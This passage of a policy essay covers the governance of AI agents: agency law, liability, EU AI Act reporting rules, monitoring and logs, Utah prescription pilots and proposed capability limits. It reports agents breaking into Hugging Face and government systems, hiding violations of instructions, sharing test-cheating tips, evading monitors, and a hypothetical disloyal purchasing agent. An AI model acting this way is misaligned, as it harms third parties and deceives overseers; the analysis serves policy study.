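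One problem is information asymmetry, where the agent has information the principal lacks. An employer cannot be sure how good an applicant is, or later how well an employee did the work. A shop that rents a general-purpose agent has the same difficulty. The law requires human agents to pass on facts they know their principal would want, but this rule is hard to apply to a model because scientists still have no settled way to find out what a model "knows".

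An agent's authority is hard to define because instructions are never complete. Kolt describes a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which site to use, what to sell or how to advertise. Agency law expects a human agent to interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principal wants, so that they ask more often. Questions about the overall plan would help, but if the agent asked about every step, people would probably approve the requests without reading them carefully.

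Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit. Even if an AI agent has no self-interest, it can be disloyal because the company behind it has its own interests. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because its company has a deal with that seller. The user has paid less than the limit and never learns about the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

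Delegation to subagents adds further difficulties. A human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if the principal seems to consent, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. AutoGPT could already create subagents in 2023. Kolt asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human principal, who may know much less about the subagent's work.

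### Why the usual remedies suit people better

The usual ways of keeping human agents in line, which Kolt doubts will work on artificial ones, are incentives, monitoring and enforcement.

Incentives such as bonuses depend on the agent valuing money, which AI models do not do by default. A developer could build an agent to value its own funds, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Bonuses also address motivation, while AI agents often fail because they lack competence. Paying a customer-service agent more would not stop it from misstating an unfamiliar policy.

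Training is a more direct incentive than pay, because a developer can reward the desired behaviour many thousands of times. Kolt's objection is therefore stronger for deployers than for developers, since deployers usually cannot retrain the models they rent. But developers can also reward the wrong behaviour by accident, as OpenAI did when its training encouraged some agents to communicate in unauthorised ways.

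Monitoring works on employees partly because they work at a speed a manager can follow. Agents can work much faster and in larger numbers, and may do things that nobody thought to look for. Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see something circular in asking people to check systems that are supposed to outperform them. AI monitors can keep up with agents, but they can have the same weaknesses. Even if monitoring finds every problem, it does not by itself prevent or punish any of them.

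Enforcement relies on punishments such as dismissal or fines, which do not deter a model. A business can switch its agent off, but that becomes expensive once it depends on the agent. If a developer tried to make punishment effective by training an agent to value its own freedom, the agent might resist being switched off.

All this is a good argument against punishing software but a weaker one against relying on liability, because courts can fine the companies that build and use it. Kolt agrees, and proposes dividing liability among developers, deployers and users according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. A principal could also be liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent.

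Some older rules would have perverse effects if courts applied them unchanged to AI agents. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing can depend on how much control the principal has, so a firm might reduce its liability by controlling its AI agent less. Courts also usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, so the deployer of an opaque agent might escape liability by showing that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. But Kolt warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care could lead large developers to leave the market for them to smaller firms with fewer resources for safety.

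### People outside the relationship

Computer scientists usually consider two parties, the agent and the person who sets its goal. Riedl and Desai argue that this leaves out the person the agent does business with, whom agency law has always included. If a human agent names the principal and has authority to make a deal, the contract is between the principal and the other side. If the agent conceals the principal, the other side can hold the agent to the contract, but nobody can sue software this way. For example, bots book restaurant tables and resell the reservations, and if no diner turns up, the restaurant may have nobody to charge.

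Riedl and Desai propose that developers train agents to disclose whom they act for and to be loyal to that person within the law. This would help the restaurant, but would do much less for the customer's mother or Hugging Face, who never chose to deal with anyone's agent.

Greater loyalty could even make outsiders worse off, because an agent that serves only its user may shift harms onto everyone else. Kolt therefore wants agents to serve a wider set of interests. Riedl and Desai would regard some of this as disloyal. For instance, they object to an agent paying more to buy from a seller committed to ending animal cruelty when its user never asked for that. A possible compromise is for agents to follow users' wishes about their own money but refuse to seriously harm strangers. Many disputes would remain over which harms are serious, and a company that trains its agents would be deciding them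 for everyone who uses its product.

### Many hands

Even when outsiders know an agent harmed them, they may be unable to show who was at fault. Suppose a burglar sees the courier's note, learns the mother's flat is empty and steals belongings worth £6,000. One company trained the model, another wrote the scaffolding, the shop set the permissions and the courier firm stored the note. Each can point to something the others should have done. In a 1996 paper on computing, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, a term she adapted from the study of government.

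If an expert would charge £15,000 to work out which company was careless, the mother will probably not sue over a £6,000 loss. The companies then have little reason to prevent the next loss, even though their combined carelessness caused this one. Kolt also cites a suggestion that firms may deliberately arrange their supply chains to obscure responsibility.

The law has partial remedies. Under joint liability, an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible firms, which then divide it among themselves. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 takes this approach and explicitly covers software. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers individuals' injuries, damaged property and lost personal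 data, but not purely financial losses, so the flour mill could not use it to recover its losses from the banks. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make claims over careless use of AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

Liability for carelessness also provides no remedy when nobody was careless. If each of the six banks had good reason to cut its customer's limit, the mill has nobody to sue, however good the evidence. More generally, Reid and colleagues point out that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. In such cases, someone has to be responsible for the system as a whole before anything goes wrong.

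### What the EU's AI Act requires

Regulation can create that kind of responsibility, and the AI Act is the most extensive attempt so far. Many of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mainly by their use. Software that assesses individuals for loans generally counts as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably does not, whatever its permissions, because customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act's classification therefore does not follow premises 1 and 2, under which risk rises with autonomy and action scope.

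Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and stop it, and the Act specifically mentions their tendency to trust machines too much. After a system is sold, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. This monitoring could in principle reveal a problem like the mill's, although each provider would still have data only on its own customers.

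Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread incidents or disruption of critical infrastructure.

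The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models, including incident reports for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit checks | 2 December 2027 |
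| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's articles on monitoring and incident reports will probably have little to apply to before December 2027. The EU did not postpone the articles themselves, but they cover high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the ones it delayed. Even after that date, a firm can keep selling a type of system that was already on the market without meeting the new requirements, if it does not significantly change the design.

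The bodies writing standards for the EU's AI Act missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, when Parliament's research service updated the timeline, they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

The delay satisfies few people. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only delay the rules. Someone who thinks the Act requires too little could make much the same complaint. Firms still have to prepare for the rules, and the public does not yet benefit from them.

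### Systemic risk and the duty to report

The EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models are already in force, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not suspend them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, test the model, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to interests such as health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer through the firms that build on its model. The European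 Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on grounds that include its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools.

This definition resembles premise 3 and, through access to tools, premise 2. It fits correlated failure well, such as one model's fault appearing in 40 shops, but it fits the Hugging Face break-in less well, because the agents did not reach Hugging Face through a product built on OpenAI's model. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model's release, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of that attack. So it is unclear how far the reporting duty covers the kind of incident that has given the most cause for concern.

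The deadline for reporting serious incidents is also vague. The text of the law in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* only requires developers to report them "without undue delay". Nolan says Article 55 gives developers 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, but the Act's fixed limits are in Article 73, which covers high-risk systems. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets similar limits.

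The 2026 amendments give regulators more power over some agents. The EU's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can inspect premises, order access to a system, require a company to keep records, and fine companies that do not comply up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day. National authorities generally remain responsible for agents that a business builds on another company's model. The many-hands problem may therefore also arise among regulators, with one responsible for the model and another for the agent.

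### Reporting rules elsewhere

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered incidents such as OpenAI's agents taking over the German wiki.

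California's definition suggests that Johnston is right about the wiki. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which is closer to what happened, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Agents sharing tips for cheating in tests would be hard to fit into that category, even if the same habits later contributed to something worse.

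OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission, which would not tell journalists when it received the report. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June. If OpenAI knew by then, a 15-day limit would have expired on 6 July, three days before its agents broke into the application they used to reach Hugging Face. A report by that deadline might have led a regulator to ask whether other agents were doing the same thing, though it would not necessarily have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff already had warnings and did not connect them. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident on 5 September, 76 days after the 21 June visits.

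OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misaligned behaviour as a research question, to be covered in publications about its models. It had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and announced it much sooner. In September it promised a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment during training, testing and use, including cases that are not security incidents. The framework could cover more than California's law does. However, OpenAI would decide what counts and could change the rules, and the more embarrassing an incident is, the more its disclosure hurts the company. The framework also would not bind competitors, so a company that disclosed more than they did could look less safe.

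Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary and deals more with deployment than disclosure. It advises organisations to limit agents' tools and autonomy from the start, decide which steps need human approval, test and monitor agents, and inform users. This helps a shop that wants to be careful but does not know how, but it gives no new financial reason to check thoroughly to a shop that already knows how and finds a basic check cheaper.

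Guidance can gain legal force indirectly if courts treat it as evidence of what a careful firm would do. Riedl and Desai describe how eBay's spending of almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including a system to deal with counterfeit goods, helped it win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. A deployer that ignored Singapore's advice might likewise find it harder to defend itself, though this matters only if someone can bring a claim against it.

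### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Claims, incident reports and inspections all depend on finding out which agent did what. Kolt describes three measures that would make this easier: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They come from *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and others, which also discusses what the measures could mean for privacy and the concentration of power.

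An agent identifier is a label that accompanies an agent's requests and shows that an AI agent is involved. It could also name the operator and give their contact details. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares agents without identifiers to satellites that keep colliding with things after their owners have lost track of them. With such an identifier, the moderators of the German wiki could have contacted OpenAI in June instead of deleting pages one by one.

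A plain name is easy to forge, so an identifier needs something like a digital signature that other people cannot copy. Websites would also have to turn away agents without an identifier, or dishonest operators would leave it out. But if an agent carries the same identifier everywhere, websites can combine their records and learn that the person who asked about a cancer drug is also looking for a new job. Giving the agent a different identifier on each site prevents this, but some organisation must then keep the list that connects them, and it can use that list to trace everyone.

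Real-time monitoring uses software to watch an agent's actions as they happen and flag or block dangerous ones. Unlike the other two measures, it can stop harm before it is complete. It is also the most intrusive, because the monitor needs access to everything the agent handles, including the customer's messages and the shop's prices. It is often cheapest to run at the few companies that host the models. If the law required monitoring there, those companies would learn even more about other firms' business and could decide what other people's agents may do. People who run open-weight models on their own computers would either escape the rule or lose some of their independence.

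Activity logs record what an agent did so that someone can investigate later. They intrude less on privacy if the deployer keeps them and hands them over only after an incident, but a deployer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to delete them. Keeping logs for longer helps investigators but also increases the damage if someone steals them. The AI Act will require firms to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months once those rules apply.

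Uptake has been uneven. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule does not give websites a way to identify who operates an agent, and Staufer and colleagues found in their index that most agents did not even disclose by default that they were AI. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues still listed standards for agent identity as missing infrastructure. Leading developers keep extensive logs and run monitors on some of their own agents. This is roughly what one would expect from the externality example, because logs and monitors help a firm find its own faults, while identifiers mostly benefit outsiders who want to trace an agent to the firm.

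## More governance or different governance

Requiring identifiers for agents would add to companies' existing duties. Other proposals would change who does the checking, or ban some systems. People who accept most of the six premises still disagree sharply about which to choose.

### Oversight that loosens with experience

One approach is to match oversight to an agent's autonomy and scope of action, and to relax it as the agent builds a track record. Utah began testing this in medicine in October 2026, with a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Becker's Hospital Review*, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

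This plan follows premises 1 and 2. The short list limits the damage a bad decision can do, and the physician checks most closely when she knows least about the AI. She also avoids approving thousands of similar prescriptions one by one, which people tend to do without much thought.

How much she can learn depends on how many prescriptions she checks. The table gives her chance of seeing at least one error at each stage.

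| Prescriptions checked | If 1 in 100 is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong | If 1 in 10,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100, before patients get them | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Next 400, afterwards | 98% | 33% | 4% |
| 3,000 sampled over 30 weeks | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

The table assumes one prescription per patient, independent errors and a physician who recognises every error. The last row also assumes that the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and that the physician checks a tenth of them, roughly the share in an earlier Utah pilot. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes that pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for $4 each after physicians have verified the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

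If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3%. After 500 prescriptions with no errors found, the limit is 0.6%, or about one in 170. If she recognises only half of the errors she sees, both limits double. The early stages can therefore expose an AI that is bad at the job, but probably not one with a rare and serious fault.

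Weekly sampling can find rarer faults, but the AI may repeat them many times first. As with Anthropic's transcripts, it takes about 3/*p* checks to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs at rate *p*. If the physician samples a tenth of prescriptions, the AI will have written about 30/*p* by then, and about 30 of those will contain the error, however rare it is. Reaching that point takes 30 weeks for a one-in-1,000 error and nearly six years for a one-in-10,000 error. Because 30 rashes may be acceptable but 30 deaths would not be, the share of prescriptions sampled should depend on the worst harm the agent can do.

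Sampling works better against sudden, common faults. If an update made 5% of prescriptions wrong, the next week's sample would almost certainly reveal it, though about 50 patients would already have received a wrong prescription. Sampling doesn't help when the reviewing physician would make the same mistake. For example, doctors usually avoid prescribing retinoid creams during pregnancy, but if a patient doesn't mention in her answers that she is pregnant, the reviewing physician won't know either.

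Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, Deseret News (2026) reports. Physicians also disagree with one another, so the other 1% is not an error rate. Utah's medical licensing board still strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in an April letter, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state's AI office describes pilot agreements like this one as 12-month tests rather than endorsements, and the Nolla pilot began less than six months after the letter.

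Graded oversight seems right for an agent whose job is narrow and whose mistakes a reviewer can recognise. It is weaker where premise 5 is strongest, because a clean record is then weak evidence that the reviewer missed nothing.

### No full autonomy at all

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued for a fixed limit on autonomy rather than rules that tighten as autonomy increases. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they wrote that the risks to people grow as a user cedes more control, and that the benefits of ceding all of it do not justify the risks. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People found the error by checking the report against other warning systems, whereas a fully autonomous system might have retaliated.

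This position depends almost entirely on premise 1. The 1980 case is good evidence for that premise because the people involved had independent information and strong reasons to use it. Many human checks don't meet these conditions. If a user approves nearly everything, stopping one step short of full autonomy may add very little safety.

A ban on the highest of Mitchell and her colleagues' levels, agents that write and run new code by themselves, would also cover some low-risk agents and miss some dangerous ones. Many coding agents now work this way, often on a machine where the worst outcome is a few hours of lost work, while an agent that cannot write code could still empty a bank account. A narrower ban, on agents that nobody can stop, would be easier to defend, but it would not have covered the agents in the July attack, since OpenAI could have ended the test at any time. A rule that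 any irreversible action must involve a person with the evidence and time to judge it would keep most of what is persuasive in the 1980 example.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical of special controls on AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, companies and regulators will have time to learn from small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to trust a system with important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well.

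They therefore favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful models in few hands. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, so they would put the defence in the recipient's email filter. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields, as they do other products. The position is mostly consistent with premises 1 and 2, since it holds that deployers choose how much autonomy to allow and should limit it. It contradicts the broad form of premise 6, that the usual mixture of law, insurance and professional caution cannot keep up.

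Several of the 2026 incidents support them. PyPI's ordinary defences removed Claude's malicious package in about an hour. The UK AI Security Institute contained its runaway agents about as quickly once it noticed them. Separate logins, which are a standard precaution, would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to find one another.

The break-in at Hugging Face counts against this view because the agents caused the damage during a trial, before anyone had given them important work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover problems safely at that stage. Sector rules also depend on a system's purpose, so they could miss an agent that is assigned to fill in a spreadsheet but attacks a software company or a health portal. Resilience depends on warning too, and Australia could not investigate or repair a June breach before OpenAI mentioned it in September. Even a resilience policy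 therefore seems to need at least one rule specific to AI developers, a duty to tell the people their agents have affected.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

When OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had got into Australian and American government databases, many commentators called the agents rogue. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects that the word implies the agents independently decided to do something forbidden, and that nothing in the disclosures showed OpenAI had forbidden it. The agents had routine data to collect and turned to hacking techniques when websites did not supply it. OpenAI could have told them to stay out of private servers, and in Higgins's view, calling them rogue excuses the company for failing to do so.

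He finds the same deflection in OpenAI's statement that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". In 53 known cases, the data included images that people had uploaded. By making the agents its subject, the sentence leaves out whoever gave them both the images and internet access.

Higgins accepts premise 1 only in the limited sense that nobody approved each step. He relies mainly on premise 6, because he thinks companies will avoid responsibility if the public lets them. He is right on the main point. A company decided what access the agents had, what tasks they got and who was watching them, and governance can change all of these.

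His account of the agents' behaviour fits the data-collection cases better than the July attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents in that attack acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it. This affects what the law should require. If agents only do what nobody has prohibited, a company can mostly solve the problem with better instructions. If they sometimes ignore a prohibition, the company also has to test whether they obey, limit what they can access and monitor them.

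Chan and colleagues answered the general form of Higgins's objection in 2023. They argue that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from people to the system. They compare it to negligent hiring, where a court holds an employer liable for harm an employee caused. The employer had to hire carefully because the employee would be free to act, so that freedom is no excuse. They would also look beyond the individual developer to the economic incentives and company culture behind a decision.

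Chan and colleagues agree with critics that talk of AI agency can obscure the people who build these systems, including badly treated workers. But they still defend the word, because people who insist that software cannot have agency in any sense will find it harder to notice when they are giving up control to it. A survey they cite found that people tended to hold developers, rather than robots, responsible for what the robots did. This is only mildly reassuring, because the robots were fictional and the stories about them did not come from a company's press office. Calling software an "agent" is a useful description of how it works, but calling it "rogue" adds a judgement about blame, and a company that says this about its own product should expect suspicion.

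### Limits on capability

None of the six premises is directly about capability, so proposals to limit capability or how fast it grows also depend on the claim that models are improving faster than people are learning to monitor them. The evidence for premise 5 makes this claim plausible, since UK AISI found recent models harder to oversee than earlier ones.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Under the proposal, labs would agree on a series of thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the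 first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

The best argument for a shared limit is that a company acting cautiously on its own can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI says it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Companies are unlikely to keep up voluntary delays of this length if competitors use the time to get ahead. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

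They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A model reads text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

Perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*]

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving well.

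Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's older models. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 for overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

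Kaplan also considers the measure easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any piece of text containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones. If a developer divides the same text into half as many pieces and the model assigns the whole text the same probability, the perplexity rises, for example, from 4 to 16. Measuring per character would fix this problem.

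The remaining drawback of a limit on loss is that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is a serious objection, because the limit could slow capability gains while making models less safe.

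Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more about overhang. While the limit lasts, researchers keep finding better training methods that they are not allowed to use fully, and capability could jump if the limit ends or a company breaks it. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues propose restricting research on pretraining methods as well, which would be far more intrusive than limiting finished models. They add that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that the delay may still be worthwhile.

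Capping computing power avoids some of the problems with loss, since chips are easier to count than abilities are to measure. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for limits on AI, gives the example of a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training. But as training methods improve, a given ability requires less computing power, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable models.

Kaplan proposes tracking not only loss but also overall capability after training, ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants at least as much attention given to AI's share of development work and to progress in monitoring as to the usual performance measures. The ability to evade monitoring looks like the best basis for a limit because it is closest to the danger the limit is meant to address, but it is hard to measure in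 a model that may recognise the test. No limit on future models would help someone harmed by an existing agent that had excessive permissions.

### A ban in law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban on superintelligent AI rather than an agreement between companies, and they cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced their bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and seek similar bans abroad. A company that evaded the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison.

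Unlike the labs' proposals, a law comes with enforcement. It also avoids the awkwardness of letting companies set their own limits. Pachocki wrote in a September essay that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

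The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on how a court read "broad", this could include models already on sale. Most writers also set a much higher bar for superintelligence than matching people. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown, but interpretability researchers cannot yet confirm that such a capability is gone.

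Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, until people understand alignment and regulation better. He opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. The bill aims for international agreements, but American developers would have to stop even without them. A temporary pause with a stated condition for ending it would address much of Marcus's criticism and be quite close to what OpenAI says it wants.

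### What too much governance would cost

If Utah required a physician to approve all 1,000 acne prescriptions a week, at three minutes each, the reviews would take her 50 hours. If one prescription in 1,000 was wrong, she would catch at most one error a week. She could have used those hours for 200 fifteen-minute appointments, which are probably worth more when the treatment's worst effect is usually a rash.

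Lost benefits are easy to overlook because nobody records them as incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy hopes its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* will lighten workloads, reduce interruptions in patients' medication and widen access to care. A patient who has a stroke because nobody renewed her blood-pressure tablets will not appear in any log of AI errors. The hoped-for benefits are unproven, but a fair comparison has to count harm from delay as well as harm from the agent.

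Rules can also favour large companies. If compliance costs every company £500,000 a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns £1 billion and 25% for one that earns £2 million. Exempting small companies would reduce this burden but could leave large deployments unregulated, since a company with one employee can run thousands of agents. The effect of capability limits is harder to predict. They hold back the leading companies and give others time to catch up, but if the leaders negotiate the limits, they may choose ones that suit them. OpenAI describes competition as a protection against concentrated power, which is a good reason to include outsiders when rival labs agree on how fast to develop AI.

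Enforcement can require surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong. In the 2023 essay *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. They run or ran a company that hopes to build it, so they had an interest in this conclusion. Their reasoning is still sound in one respect, because as systems become cheaper to build, more people can build them, and enforcing a ban means watching all of those people. A rule aimed at a few companies with huge data centres is much less intrusive than one that must also cover people running open-weight models at home.

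### Facts and values

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Higgins's critics think agents sometimes ignore explicit rules. A developer could test this by giving agents the same impossible tasks with and without a clear ban on entering other people's systems. Kaplan and Pachocki could check whether pretraining loss predicts how well their companies' models evade monitors. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow adoption, and counting the agents with authority over payments, prescriptions or power supplies would give an earlier indication of whether they are right than counting chatbot users would.

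Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If everyone in Utah agreed that the AI made one error in 1,000 prescriptions and physicians made one in 500, a person who cared mainly about results would let the AI prescribe. A person who believed that a human should answer for each decision might refuse, even knowing that physicians would make more errors. Similarly, OpenAI would build superintelligence once people could control it, while the sponsors of the Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit it outright.

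Setting the burden of proof depends on both the evidence and a judgment about who should bear the risk. After 500 prescriptions in which physicians had found no errors, one patient in 170 might still be getting the wrong treatment. Nolla and a critic could accept both facts and still disagree about who should bear that risk until there is more data. In Utah's pilot, the physician's approval protects the first 100 patients, and later patients bear more of the risk.
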